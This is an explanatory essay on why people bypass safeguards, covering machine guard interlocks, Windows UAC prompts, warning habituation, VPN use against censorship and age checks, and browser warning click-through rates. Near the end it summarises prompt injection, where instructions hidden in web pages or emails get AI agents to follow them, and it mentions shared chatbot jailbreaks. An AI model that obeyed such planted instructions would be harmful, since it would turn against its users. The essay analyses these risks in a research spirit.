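Habituation should spread between safeguards that look alike, but the budget theory implies that even unrelated safeguards affect each other, because they all draw on the same budget of effort. A tiresome password rule could make people less careful with memory sticks. By the same logic, a quick override for a false alarm could help by leaving people with more patience for the next safeguard.

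### Guards on industrial machines

Factory workers also bypass physical safeguards, often because the safeguards get in the way of the job. A guard is a fence or cover that keeps people away from moving parts. Many guards have an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the guard. Workers can defeat an interlock by making the switch behave as if the guard were closed. The international standard for interlocks, ISO 14119, *Safety of machinery* (2024), lists objects they use to do this, including screws, coins, adhesive tape and string.

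Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth surveyed 940 German safety experts for *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (2006). On average, the experts estimated that workers in metalworking companies had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%. Inspectors also analysed 202 cases and asked the machine operators for their views.

Workers most often defeated guards while setting up a machine or fixing a fault, because they needed to watch the machine move and the guard blocked their view or stopped the movement. Some machines couldn't perform certain tasks with the guard working. A worker in that position may be paying full attention to the safeguard, and a brighter warning sign wouldn't change what they do.

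But workers didn't always judge the danger well. Operators rated the hazard of a defeated guard much lower than inspectors did. Lüken and colleagues point out that defeating a guard often has no bad consequences for the worker and speeds up the work, which encourages people to do it again. As with rare tornadoes, people can come to underestimate the danger after years without an accident.

*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024 by the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), reports a newer survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, conducted between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that 27% of machines had defeated safeguards, with 17% defeated only during certain tasks and 10% permanently. In woodworking and metalworking the figure was almost 40%.

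Reported bypassing varied widely by type of safeguard. About 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, which someone has to open and close during the job, compared with 32% for fixed guards and 15% for protective devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when a person breaks a beam. DGUV explains that protective devices are generally less of a hindrance. We would expect this pattern if workers bypass safeguards to save effort, and habituation doesn't obviously explain it.

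Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. In companies that tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, against 23% in companies that didn't. An accident caused by a defeated safeguard was reported by 37% of respondents in tolerant companies and 18% in the others. Tolerance may encourage workers to defeat safeguards, but managers may also tolerate it because their machines can't be set up with the safeguards working.

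All these figures are estimates by people who chose to answer, many of whom the researchers reached through trade fairs and social media. They also can't show whether defeating one guard makes a worker more likely to defeat another. They do show a different and lasting harm, since a guard that one worker defeats permanently no longer protects the next, who may not know it has been defeated. According to EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), an article about the survey, defeated safeguards cause about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany.

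Safety engineers respond by trying to remove the reason for defeating the guard. *Machine safety* (2012), from KAN, the German commission that represents workplace safety in standard-setting, gives designers three steps. They should first give workers as little reason as possible to defeat the safeguard through the machine's design. Then they should make defeating it harder, for instance with a switch that responds only to a matching coded part. Finally, they should have the machine's controls detect implausible signals, such as ones indicating that a guard never opens.

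An ISO standard includes an annex on assessing the motivation to defeat an interlock, so a designer has to think about every task a worker will perform, not only normal production. For example, if setting up a machine requires watching it move, the designer can add a mode in which it runs slowly with the guard open while the operator holds down a button. The operator can then use this safer override instead of dangerously defeating the interlock.

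KAN notes that workers defeat guards even on machines that have safe modes, usually because the safeguard restricts their view or slows them down. Workers will go back to the workaround unless the override is nearly as convenient.

### Windows User Account Control

Microsoft faced a similar problem when it designed Windows Vista. Most home computers had a single user account with full administrator rights, and many programs were written to rely on those rights. A virus the user ran by mistake got the same rights and could change anything on the system. User Account Control (UAC) gave programs limited rights by default. If a program needed more, the screen dimmed and a prompt asked the user to approve. Users with administrator accounts could approve just by clicking.

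Vista's users complained loudly about its prompts. In *User Account Control* (2008), Microsoft vice president Ben Fathi published figures from customers who had agreed to share data. During Vista's first months, they saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions (the time from logging on to logging off, up to 24 hours). Windows itself caused about 40% of all prompts, and downloading a program with Internet Explorer often produced two in a row.

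Users approved 89% of Vista's prompts. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could say specifically why a prompt had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one. Fathi worried that people were approving out of habit. They may also have had little reason to read the prompts. Checking a warning is worthwhile only if you can tell a real danger from a false alarm, and Fathi admitted that the prompts were hard to decipher. With new designs for Windows 7, 83% of participants could explain why they were seeing the prompt.

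An update to Vista, Service Pack 1, provides a rough test of whether fewer prompts make people more selective. The share of sessions with a prompt fell to 33%. If people had been approving dangerous requests only because they saw too many prompts, one might expect the approval rate to fall too, but it rose slightly, to 91%. These figures can't show whether people were choosing better, because the mix of requests also changed and nobody knows how many were dangerous.

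Microsoft also intended the prompts to make software companies rewrite their programs to need fewer rights. "The reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users," David Cross, a manager on the team, told a security conference, according to CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008). Annoyed users would then complain to the companies. The evidence here is more encouraging, as the number of programs and tasks that triggered prompts had fallen 78% by August 2008, from 775,312 to 168,149.

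The prompts probably contributed to the improvement, since a company whose program triggered one every time had an obvious reason to fix it. But they can't account for all of it. Fathi acknowledges that people install less software as their computers get older, which also reduces prompts, and there was no comparison group without UAC. Still, approval rates don't measure this benefit. Even users who approved every prompt without reading it added to the pressure on developers, and a program that no longer needs administrator rights does less damage if an attacker takes it over.

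Getting that benefit took users time, and some turned UAC off. CRN reports that 88% of Vista users kept it on, which Cross cited as a success, but about one in eight ran without it.

For Windows 7, Microsoft tested how many prompts it could remove. It gave half of a group of users Vista's setting and the other half a quieter one that prompted them only when programs tried to change the system, not when they changed Windows settings themselves. DeVaan reports in *Update on UAC* that people found prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. They saw that many in about 1 session in 7 with Vista's setting and 1 in 24 with the quieter one. Malware infections did not differ meaningfully between the two groups.

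The result suggests that the extra prompts gave little protection to the people who saw them. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because DeVaan doesn't say how many people took part or how many infections there were, and a small trial could easily miss a difference when infections are so rare. DeVaan also says that cleverly written malware avoids actions that trigger a prompt. Microsoft made the quieter setting the default.

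That Windows 7 setting reduced prompts by letting some of Windows' own components obtain administrator rights without the user's approval, which gave attackers a new target. According to Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025), malware can exploit these silent approvals to get past UAC. UAC's replacement, Administrator protection, removes them and requires users to approve every administrative action. Microsoft recommends that they do so with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.

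Microsoft warns that some users may see more prompts as a result, and it again asks developers to write programs that need fewer rights. It withdrew Administrator protection from testing in January 2026 because of a reliability problem, then included it in that autumn's Windows release. *Windows 11 version 26H2 now generally available* describes the feature as one organizations can enable, so many users won't see the extra prompts unless an administrator turns it on.

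## Does habit carry over from routine notices to serious warnings?

Most of the on-screen notices that people dismiss have nothing to do with safety, such as update announcements, confirmation boxes and cookie requests. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) cites figures showing that Android users received an average of 26 notifications a day, not counting apps such as Skype that send very large numbers of them. If people get used to these notices, they may also pay less attention to a security warning that looks similar, even the first time they see it. This effect would be called generalization.

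Earlier studies had hinted that habit carries over. In a 2008 laboratory study by Egelman, Cranor and Hong, some people disregarded a phishing warning because they confused it with one they had seen earlier. Sunshine and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had correctly judged the risk of a certificate warning on a library's website wrongly assumed the same risk on a bank's. The library example may be a misunderstanding rather than habituation, since those people remembered the earlier warning and drew the wrong lesson from it. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) notes that researchers have offered both explanations for why people dismiss security notices. A clearer warning could correct a misunderstanding, but it won't help people who no longer read warnings.

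### License agreements and cookie notices

In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell looked for signs of earlier training in a field experiment. They showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, in 12 versions that differed in features such as the wording of the request and the buttons. Polite requests and button labels that pointed to a voluntary decision made people less likely to consent. Findings in social psychology had suggested that politeness would increase consent. The researchers think it did so slightly, but that this was outweighed by a stronger tendency to accept a dialog more blindly the more it looked like an end-user license agreement, the legal text people must accept before using a program.

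Böhme and Köpsell suspect that years of license agreements had trained people to click "accept". Their experiment can't prove this because it varied only the dialog. They would have needed to compare people who had seen many license agreements with people who had seen few.

People may also have had a good reason for their choices. Refusing a license agreement usually means going without the program, so accepting one unread can be sensible. When a request is polite and its button suggests a free choice, people understand that they can say no, and some do. The researchers recorded how long people took and whether they opened the online help, to separate careful answers from automatic ones. These measures can help identify who was thinking, but they can't explain why the others weren't.

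Since then, people have had far more practice clicking on consent dialogs. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and requires websites to ask before using cookies, small files that can track visitors, for purposes such as marketing. *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2020) cites a survey that found cookie notices on 62% of the websites it sampled in June 2018.

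People spend little time on cookie notices. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz and colleagues timed about 29,000 website visitors who responded to one within three minutes. The median time was four seconds whether the notice offered no choice or two options. It rose to seven or eight seconds when visitors could choose among several categories of cookies or several companies. Visitors took no longer with two options than with no choice, which looks like a reflex, though someone who always declines cookies doesn't need more than four seconds either.

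The resulting clicks often don't reflect what people want. Machuletz and Böhme tested 150 university students in two countries and gave some of them a highlighted button that accepted everything. Those students agreed to cookies for more purposes than the control group did and were worse at recalling what they had agreed to. When reminded, they regretted it more often. In an experiment reported in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), participants took a quiz on a privacy policy. When a low score didn't block consent, 97.3% of those who scored below 80% consented.

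These results fit the idea that consent dialogs teach people to agree without reading. But a misleading button or an unreadable policy would have much the same effect on someone who had never seen a cookie notice. The studies also didn't test whether participants then treated security warnings less carefully.

### A warning after 14 harmless notices

The 2019 experiment by Vance and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning how many harmless notices people saw before a warning. The researchers recruited 600 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For about five minutes, participants looked at web pages and said whether each picture of Batman was a photograph or a cartoon. They had ten seconds per picture and believed that each mistake would take 5 cents off a 50-cent bonus, although everyone got the full bonus.

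To make participants feel at risk, the researchers told them that the pages came from random outside websites and that they were visiting them at their own risk. The pages were actually screenshots. The deception seems to have worked, since one participant wrote, "I got bamboozled," and participants rated the security messages well above 5 out of 10 for realism.

After each picture, a small box showed the participant's score, and the participant had to click "continue". The box was styled like the Firefox browser's request to share the user's location with a website. Half of the participants saw a security message after their first picture, before any score box, and the other half saw it after their fifteenth picture, having dismissed 14 score boxes. The task ended as soon as participants responded to the security message.

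Each person saw one of four imitation Firefox messages or an unrelated image. The location request looked most like the score box, and the request to install a browser extension was the next most similar. The other two looked quite different. One offered to save an executable file, a program that could be malicious, and the other offered to open a spreadsheet containing macros, small programs that attackers often use. A careless click on either of these two could be dangerous, though neither is strictly a warning.

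The researchers used the unrelated image, a yellow duck, to check for fatigue. If people were simply tired or rushing by the fifteenth picture, they should have treated the duck differently too. Each of the ten groups had about 60 people, and the paper's statistical models give these results.

| Message | Clicked through, no notices first | Clicked through, after 14 notices | Change in response time | Change in mouse speed (pixels per millisecond) |
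|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location request | 25% | 46% | 1.1 s faster | +0.10 |
| Extension request | 25% | 39% | 0.7 s faster | +0.11 |
| Save executable file | 3% | 3% | 0.5 s faster | +0.32 |
| Open macros | 13% | 8% | 0.1 s slower | +0.18 |
| Yellow duck | – | – | 0.2 s faster | −0.10 |

The odds of clicking through the location request rose 2.6-fold, a large effect for a few minutes of practice. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. If the true starting rate was 25%, the rate after 14 notices could be between 28% and 65%.

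The evidence for the extension request is weak. The odds of clicking through it rose 1.95-fold, with a p-value of 0.047 on a one-tailed test, which can detect only a change in the predicted direction. The result would not have met the usual threshold for significance on a two-tailed test. For the other two messages, the researchers detected no change in how often people clicked through.

The small changes for the duck could easily be due to chance, so fatigue probably doesn't explain the results. But Vance and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click. The experiment had no group that sorted 15 pictures without score boxes, so it couldn't separate the effect of the boxes from that of the task.

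The results suggest that participants were paying less attention, rather than changing their minds about the danger. By the fifteenth picture, they had visited 14 supposedly risky pages without harm and might reasonably have decided that the job was safe. But that should have made them more willing to click through all four messages, and it didn't. Their reported concern also followed the same pattern whether they saw the message early or late. In a survey afterwards, people who saw the extension request after 14 notices were much more likely to say they hadn't noticed it than people who saw either of the two dissimilar messages at that point.

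As in the scanner experiment, participants had nothing to override, because the score boxes had only one button. The result therefore doesn't show whether being able to bypass a safeguard adds to the harm.

### How much depends on resemblance

Vance and colleagues conclude that habituation carries over more when a warning looks more like the notices. Click-through rates fit that conclusion, since they rose only for the two similar messages. Response times mostly fit it too, but Vance and colleagues treat the half-second change for the executable file as no change, despite its p-value of 0.021.

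The mouse speeds point against the role of resemblance, although the paper presents them as support for it. The researchers treat a faster cursor as a sign of less attention, and average speed rose from 0.48 to 0.66 pixels per millisecond. The increase was larger for the two dissimilar messages than for the two similar ones. However, people started out much slower on the dissimilar messages, which left more room for an increase.

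Finding an effect for one message and none for another also doesn't prove that the two effects differ. Going by the published odds ratios, the effects for the location request and the macro message differ by slightly more than chance would usually produce. The difference between the location request and the executable file could easily be chance, because so few people in either group agreed to save the file.

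The four messages also contained different requests. An offer to save a program makes little sense in the middle of a picture-sorting job, so people may have refused it regardless of its design. A better test would show everyone the same warning and change only its design.

### Field experiments and a brain scan

*The Fog of Warnings*, a second paper by Vance, Eargle and colleagues (*MIS Quarterly*, December 2025), reports two field experiments and one that used functional MRI. The researchers found that habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings, and that making the warnings look different or changing how people had to respond to them could reduce the carryover.

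The group had earlier described how a brain scan could test for this. The test relies on the drop in brain activity when a picture repeats, which Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) call repetition suppression in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*. If someone's brain responds to a warning they have never seen as weakly as it does to a familiar notice, the habituation has carried over.

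*Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings* describes a planned experiment in which people in a scanner would sort images and dismiss frequent notices with a trackpad. Occasionally they would see a standard warning, one with a distinctive look, or one they had to answer by moving a slider. The researchers would again use new software images to check for fatigue. They planned to look at visual areas of the brain, a region that helps tell similar memories apart, and regions that control movement.

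The researchers included movement because people may learn the action of dismissing a warning as well as its appearance. Someone who has clicked away thousands of boxes may click away a new one before working out what it is about. This automatic response is closer to habit than to habituation, and it could affect even people who have noticed the warning. A slider interrupts it because a click no longer works.

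The 2025 paper also claims that carry-over is unconscious and may occur even when people can tell a warning from a notice. If that is right, training people to recognise warnings won't be enough, because someone could pass a test on the difference and still click through a warning.

The field experiments matter most here, because participants in the 2019 study saw 14 notices within a few minutes of paid work. However, both papers come from the same research group, and Mack and colleagues found no replication of the 2019 experiment. The evidence that carry-over happens is now fairly good, but the size of the effect in everyday use is much less certain.

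### How far the habit can spread

*Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), a review of research on warnings, says habituation can have a "contamination effect across computer systems". This applies if the systems look or work alike, as they often do. Apple and Microsoft publish design guidelines that encourage consistency, so that people who know one program can easily use another. Vance and colleagues question whether this consistency is good for security, since it also makes a serious warning look like any other dialog box.

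Some researchers expect unnecessary prompts to do harm even if they don't resemble serious warnings. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (Böhme and Grossklags, 2011) argues that attention is scarce and that every false alarm or needless prompt uses up some that people may need for another warning. The company that shows the prompt doesn't bear this loss, so the paper discusses a tax on using up people's attention. Like the compliance budget, this theory predicts that a cookie notice could make people less careful with a warning that looks nothing like it.

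The 2019 experiment gives that prediction little support, because people did not click through the dissimilar messages more often. But dismissing 14 small boxes takes much less attention than a day of interruptions, so the theory could still be right over longer periods. Field data show that people have not learned to ignore all serious warnings. In Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of Chrome and Firefox, people turned back from most of the malware and phishing warnings they saw, despite all the other boxes they must have clicked away.

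People are likely to notice a distinctive warning as long as it stays rare. In the replication by Busse and colleagues, the swipe design became less effective after people had used it 20 times. If a company put a slider on every notice, its customers would probably learn to slide without reading. An unusual look or action works better when designers save it for the few warnings that matter most.

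Habituation is most likely to carry over when harmless and dangerous requests appear in the same dialog box with the same button. It is much less likely to carry over to a safeguard that looks different and requires a different action to bypass. Dismissing cookie notices doesn't give people practice at taping down the switch on a machine guard or rewording a request that a chatbot has refused. They have to discover those workarounds or learn them from someone else.

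## How a workaround learned once spreads to other blocks and other people

A person who learns a workaround for one safeguard can often use it on others, even while paying full attention to all of them. A virtual private network (VPN), for example, sends someone's internet traffic through a computer in another place, so websites and filters detect that computer's location instead of the user's. Someone who installs a VPN to watch foreign television can also use it to get past a school's filter or a government's censorship.

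Finding and installing the tool takes effort, but only once. If *F* is that effort and *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are what each blocked site is worth to a person, then getting the tool is worthwhile when:

*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ > *F*

A new block can weaken older blocks for some people while working as intended on others. Suppose someone would take the trouble to install a VPN only if the sites it unblocked were worth at least $20 to them. Two blocked news sites worth $5 each aren't enough. Then the government blocks a photo-sharing site worth $50 to the same person. The VPN is now worth $60 to them, so they install it and can read the news sites too, with almost no extra effort. Someone who values the news sites the same but the photo site at only $8 still won't install the VPN, and loses access to the photo site.

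People partly recover from habituation to a warning after a break or when the warning looks different, but neither would make them forget how to use a VPN. A VPN only helps with blocks that depend on location, though, so it won't open a machine guard or get a chatbot to answer a question it has refused.

### Instagram in China

The political scientists Hobbs and Roberts (2018) called this the gateway effect and measured it in China, where government filters known as the Great Firewall block many foreign websites. On 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, the government suddenly blocked Instagram. It had already been blocking Twitter for five years.

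After the block, anyone using Instagram from mainland China had to get past the firewall. Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 posts that users had tagged with a mainland location in September and October. An average of 6,368 people posted each day before the block and 3,376 afterwards, or 53% as many. Some of the people posting afterwards must already have had a VPN, so the share who newly learned to get past the firewall was smaller. People who tag their location may also differ from those who don't.

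Download rankings show that many people got a VPN for the first time. None of the ten most downloaded productivity apps for iPhones in China was a VPN the day before the block, but four of the top ten free ones were VPNs on the day of the block. One of them, VPN Express, rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among all iPhone apps.

The newcomers then went to sites that the government had blocked for years. Downloads of the Twitter and Facebook apps peaked that day, and the number of new Twitter accounts from mainland China rose by more than 600%. Most of these people weren't looking for politics. Almost 80% of the accounts they followed first belonged to entertainers, athletes and the like. Only 1% of their first ten tweets mentioned Hong Kong politics, compared with 3% for established users, but by their second day the newcomers discussed it about as much as established users did.

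Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped, including pages about China's leaders and the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Hobbs and Roberts argue that longtime VPN users would already have read about these subjects. But the page views came from all over the world, so the researchers couldn't count the readers in mainland China.

The block seems to have been the main cause of the rise in Twitter sign-ups. Sign-ups rose on the day of the block, not when the protests began, and Twitter use in Hong Kong showed no similar jump. Tweets mentioning Instagram also tripled. The protests might still explain some of the rise, since people may have joined Twitter for news the censors were hiding. The government reportedly imposed the block because of pictures of police using tear gas, and those pictures could have drawn some people to Twitter at the same time.

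Part of the effect lasted. Among Twitter users who discussed the dissident Liu Xiaobo's death in 2017, about three times as many had joined in the week after the block as Hobbs and Roberts would have expected from normal sign-ups. Sign-ups had risen about sixfold, so the increase came from the number of newcomers, who were individually less likely than other users to discuss him.

### When a block teaches people to get around it

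The block still did much of what the government wanted, because Instagram lost almost half of its daily users in the sample. The gateway effect therefore differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes more people look for it. Here interest in the blocked site fell, while other sites gained.

The Great Firewall also shows that a block can work well even when people can get around it. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that, before the Instagram block, Hong Kong had about 65 times as many people tweeting per internet user as mainland China. VPNs were fairly easy to get and people weren't punished for using them, but most had little reason to make the effort.

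Hobbs and Roberts expect a gateway effect mainly when a block is sudden enough to interrupt a habit, when people have no good substitute, and when they are unlikely to be punished for getting around it. China's block of Instagram met all three conditions. The most active users, judged by likes and comments, were the most likely to keep using it after the block. With Google, China slowed the service for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which may have given people time to gradually stop using it without learning to use a VPN.

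A government can also respond by making the workaround harder to use. VPN users in China reported growing difficulties from November 2014, and the authorities reportedly upgraded the firewall in January 2015. Hobbs and Roberts can't tell whether the Instagram block prompted this.

Gateway effects may occur outside censorship too. During Prohibition in the United States, people kept drinking about 60% to 70% as much alcohol as before, and the dealers who supplied them also traded in other illegal goods. The Netherlands lets coffee shops sell cannabis partly to keep cannabis users away from people who sell harder drugs. By the same reasoning, an approved override for false alarms could protect other safeguards, because people who have one have less reason to learn a workaround. This is an inference from these cases, and the China study didn't test it.

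### Age checks in the UK

Since 25 July 2025, the UK has required pornography sites and some other online services to use strong age checks, such as estimating a person's age from a photo of their face. Ofcom, the communications regulator, counted over 69 million completed checks on 32 services between July and December 2025 (*Report on the use of age assurance*, 2026). Other people instead used a VPN to appear to be in a country without the checks.

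VPN use rose sharply, but estimates differ on how long the rise lasted. The Independent (2025) reported Ofcom's early figures of about 650,000 daily users before the checks, over 1.4 million in mid-August and around 900,000 in November. Those figures came from the data company Apptopia, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act*. In 2026 Ofcom replaced them with estimates from another company, Similarweb, which show 1.2 million daily users of VPN apps before the checks and a sustained 2.2 million since.

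In the older data, VPN use was still 38% higher in November than before the checks, and the newer data show a lasting rise of 83%. So at least part of the rise probably persisted. The size of the lasting rise is much less certain, because the two companies' estimates of how many people used VPNs before the checks differ by almost a factor of two. Neither dataset shows what people used VPNs for.

The age checks seem to have deterred many people from visiting adult sites. Ofcom estimates that daily visits to about 21,000 of these sites fell by roughly a third. Some of the missing visitors may have been using VPNs that the data didn't capture. But in a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, 47% of adults said they had watched less pornography since the checks began.

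Children often got around age checks by visiting a different site, which was easier than using a VPN. Ofcom tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 and found that 8% visited a pornography site within a month. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks, and most visits lasted less than ten seconds. But almost half of the sites that children visited had no check. Five children visited pornography sites in tracking periods both before and after the law took effect. Their visits to Pornhub, the largest such site, fell from 122 to 8, but one 14-year-old who had previously visited only Pornhub then tried 25 sites. Five children are too few to show how common that was.

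BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) reports a government-commissioned survey of 2,299 children aged 11 to 17. More than half said they had chosen a website, app or game to avoid an age check, and 39% had got past a check at least once, often just by giving a false date of birth. Of those who had got past a check, 27% had used a tool or setting to change their apparent location. Another survey, by the charity Internet Matters, found that just 7% had used a VPN, so estimates of how much VPNs matter vary widely.

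Among children who had used a VPN, 56% had got past an age check, compared with 33% of those who hadn't. BMG Research found that age differences couldn't fully explain this gap. We would expect the gap if a VPN gave children access to other blocked material, but children who want to get around checks also have more reason to install a VPN.

The survey gives better evidence that one tool works on several blocks. About a quarter of the VPN users said they used it to reach certain websites, apps or games. Of these children, 53% wanted something that wasn't available in the UK, 41% weren't old enough for it and 40% were getting around a block on their school or home network. The same app gets past a copyright restriction, an age check and a school filter, though these have little in common. The survey doesn't show which block the children learned to bypass first.

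### Age checks in the United States

Researchers have followed people's behaviour more closely in the United States, where 25 states have passed age-check laws for pornography sites. Pornhub responded by blocking all users, including adults, in most of those states, while two of its largest competitors ignored the laws. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses browsing records from about 550,000 devices to compare states where Pornhub had blocked access with states where it hadn't.

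The records come from software that people agreed to install, so they include visits made through a VPN. They also identify each person's home state without relying on the device's apparent location. The table shows what happened to time spent on the 25 most popular adult sites in the second month after Pornhub closed. The last column covers only sites that restricted access, and its figures don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

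| What happened to the time | Per 100 hours on all 25 sites | Per 100 hours on sites that restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Was already on sites that ignored the law | about 50 | – |
| Continued on restricted sites, probably through a VPN | about 30 | 59 |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | about 10 | 21 |
| Stopped | about 10 | 21 |

Brown and colleagues couldn't observe VPN use directly, so they inferred it from the time people still spent on sites that should have been closed to them. People may have spent a little of that time reading Pornhub's notice about the closure. The records cover only adults and exclude private browsing. Most of the devices were desktop computers, although most people visit these sites on phones.

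The results don't fit well with the idea that people learn a workaround when they have no substitute. Two large free competitors were still open, yet nearly three times as much time stayed on the restricted sites as moved to unrestricted ones. Perhaps people don't regard the sites as interchangeable, or perhaps many already had a VPN and only had to turn it on, in which case they learned nothing new from the block.

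Search data suggest that at least some people were looking for a new tool. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, another study of the state laws, found that searches for VPN services rose 23.6% and searches for a large site that ignored the laws rose 48.1%. But searching for a VPN doesn't prove that someone installed one.

The British and American figures support the first half of the gateway effect, in which a block leads people to use a workaround. They don't show whether new VPN users go on to visit other blocked sites, because none of these studies followed those users. The evidence for that second half still comes mainly from China.

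### How people pass workarounds on

Once one person discovers a workaround and makes it public, everyone else can skip most of the effort, as happened when blogs publicized the Chromium keyword. In the earlier example, a friend who explains VPNs in five minutes might cut the cost from $20 to $3. The two news sites, worth $10 together, would then justify installing a VPN, even if the government never blocked anything else.

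Half of the children who had got past an age check told BMG Research that they had learned how from friends their age, while 21% had worked it out themselves and 10% had learned from a parent or guardian. Among children who had help setting up a VPN, however, 53% got it from a parent or guardian and 31% from friends. Friends were the main helpers in homes where the parent didn't report using a VPN.

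Tricks also spread through social media. Soon after the UK's age checks began, people reportedly fooled the face scans on Reddit and Discord with pictures of a video game character. The trade association for age-check companies told Ofcom that posts about such tricks had led to copycat attempts, though it said there were few and that well-configured checks stop most of them. People share chatbot jailbreaks in much the same way.

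More people know a workaround than use it. In another Ofcom survey, 16% of children aged 13 to 17 said they knew how to get around strong age checks, but only 5% said they had done so in the past year. Some may not have wanted to admit doing it. Still, the gap suggests that counting the people who have heard of a workaround would overstate the damage it does.

### Normalization of deviance

People can also learn from one another that ignoring a safeguard is acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a departure from the rules as normal. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Because those shuttles came home safely, engineers and managers gradually accepted damage that had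 once alarmed them.

The process can continue after the people who began it have left. An engineer who joins a team that routinely skips a check may never learn that the check was once compulsory. The team then judges the next exception against the relaxed standard, much as an "always allow" rule saved in a coding tool keeps applying after everyone has forgotten why they added it. This can happen even if the team pays attention to the risk, discusses it at every meeting and agrees each time that it is acceptable.

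A safe record can mislead a careful team too. After skipping a check 100 times without an accident, a team can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about 3% each time. For a rocket launch, or a program that can delete a company's database, 3% is enormous. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, which isn't true if an attacker is waiting for a worthwhile target.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on the blog Embrace The Red. The essay is mainly about agents, which can act on text they read. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email (prompt injection), and the agent may follow them. According to Rehberger, companies know that language models are unreliable but increasingly let them take important actions without a person checking. Usually nothing goes wrong, and companies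 relax further because "it worked last time".

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison recommended the essay in December 2025 in a short post with the same title, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Willison (2025) worries that nobody will take prompt injection seriously until it causes a disaster that makes headlines.

Rehberger's evidence is mostly the AI companies' own warnings. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all acknowledged that their products are vulnerable to attacks such as prompt injection, and they release them anyway. This shows that the companies accept a known risk, but not that they accept more of it than they used to or that a run of good luck is the reason. A company might have decided at the start that the product was worth the risk, or released it early because a competitor was about to release a similar one.

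Rehberger is right that a company can mistake the lack of a famous disaster for proof of good security, but there might also be no such disaster because the danger is smaller than security researchers think. To tell drift from a deliberate choice, someone would have to compare what a company required before its agents could act with what it requires a year later, and find out why it changed the rules. Neither writer makes this comparison.

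The closest thing to a measurement of this spread comes from factories. In Germany, estimates of how often machine guards were bypassed were higher in companies that tolerated the practice. This is consistent with workers taking their standards from the people around them, though that survey couldn't show whether the tolerance or the bypassing came first.

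## Browser security warnings: compliance measured over many redesigns

Browser makers know far more than factory inspectors about how often people bypass a safeguard, because a browser can count the warnings it shows and record what the user does next. Researchers at Google and elsewhere have published results covering tens of millions of warnings. If people inevitably learn to ignore any warning they can click through, compliance should have fallen over the years.

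### Early results from the laboratory

Early results showed low compliance. In *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues observed how 100 people responded to certificate warnings while looking up information online. On a bank's website, 90% of people using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 continued past the warning, as did 55% of those using Firefox 3, which had a more complicated warning. On a university library's website, the figures were 95% for Firefox 2, 100% for Internet Explorer 7 and 60% for Firefox 3. "People don't read warnings and don't understand them when they do read them," Lorrie Faith Cranor, one of the researchers, told SC Magazine.

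The laboratory setting may have made people less careful. Akhawe and Felt describe a later study in which Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found that most people continued. But 46% of their participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 experiment on a banking site, 36% of people using their own passwords continued past the warning, compared with 53% of all participants, some of whom were playing a role with made-up passwords.

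### 25 million real warnings

Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by studying people's normal use of their own browsers. Users who had agreed to share usage data saw 25.4 million warnings, mostly in May and June 2013. Here are the click-through rates.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For every kind of warning except Chrome's certificate warning, people turned back more often than they clicked through. The volunteers may have been more willing than other users to click through, since they had already clicked "yes" to sharing their data. The figure for Firefox's certificate warning is less reliable than the others because it comes from only 10,976 warnings, all shown to people testing early versions of the browser.

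Many of these people seem to have been making decisions. Chrome users continued past 82% of warnings about certificates from an unknown issuer but only 57% of warnings about expired ones. In Firefox, people who opened the dialog for adding an exception unticked the box that made the exception permanent 21% of the time, which someone clicking by reflex would not have done.

Other results point more towards fatigue. Of the Chrome users who continued past a certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, whereas 47% of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. People also clicked fastest through the most common error, the unknown issuer. Akhawe and Felt think this shows that people tire of warnings they see often. But a site with a homemade certificate triggers the same warning on every visit, so regular visitors may click through quickly because they recognise a false alarm.

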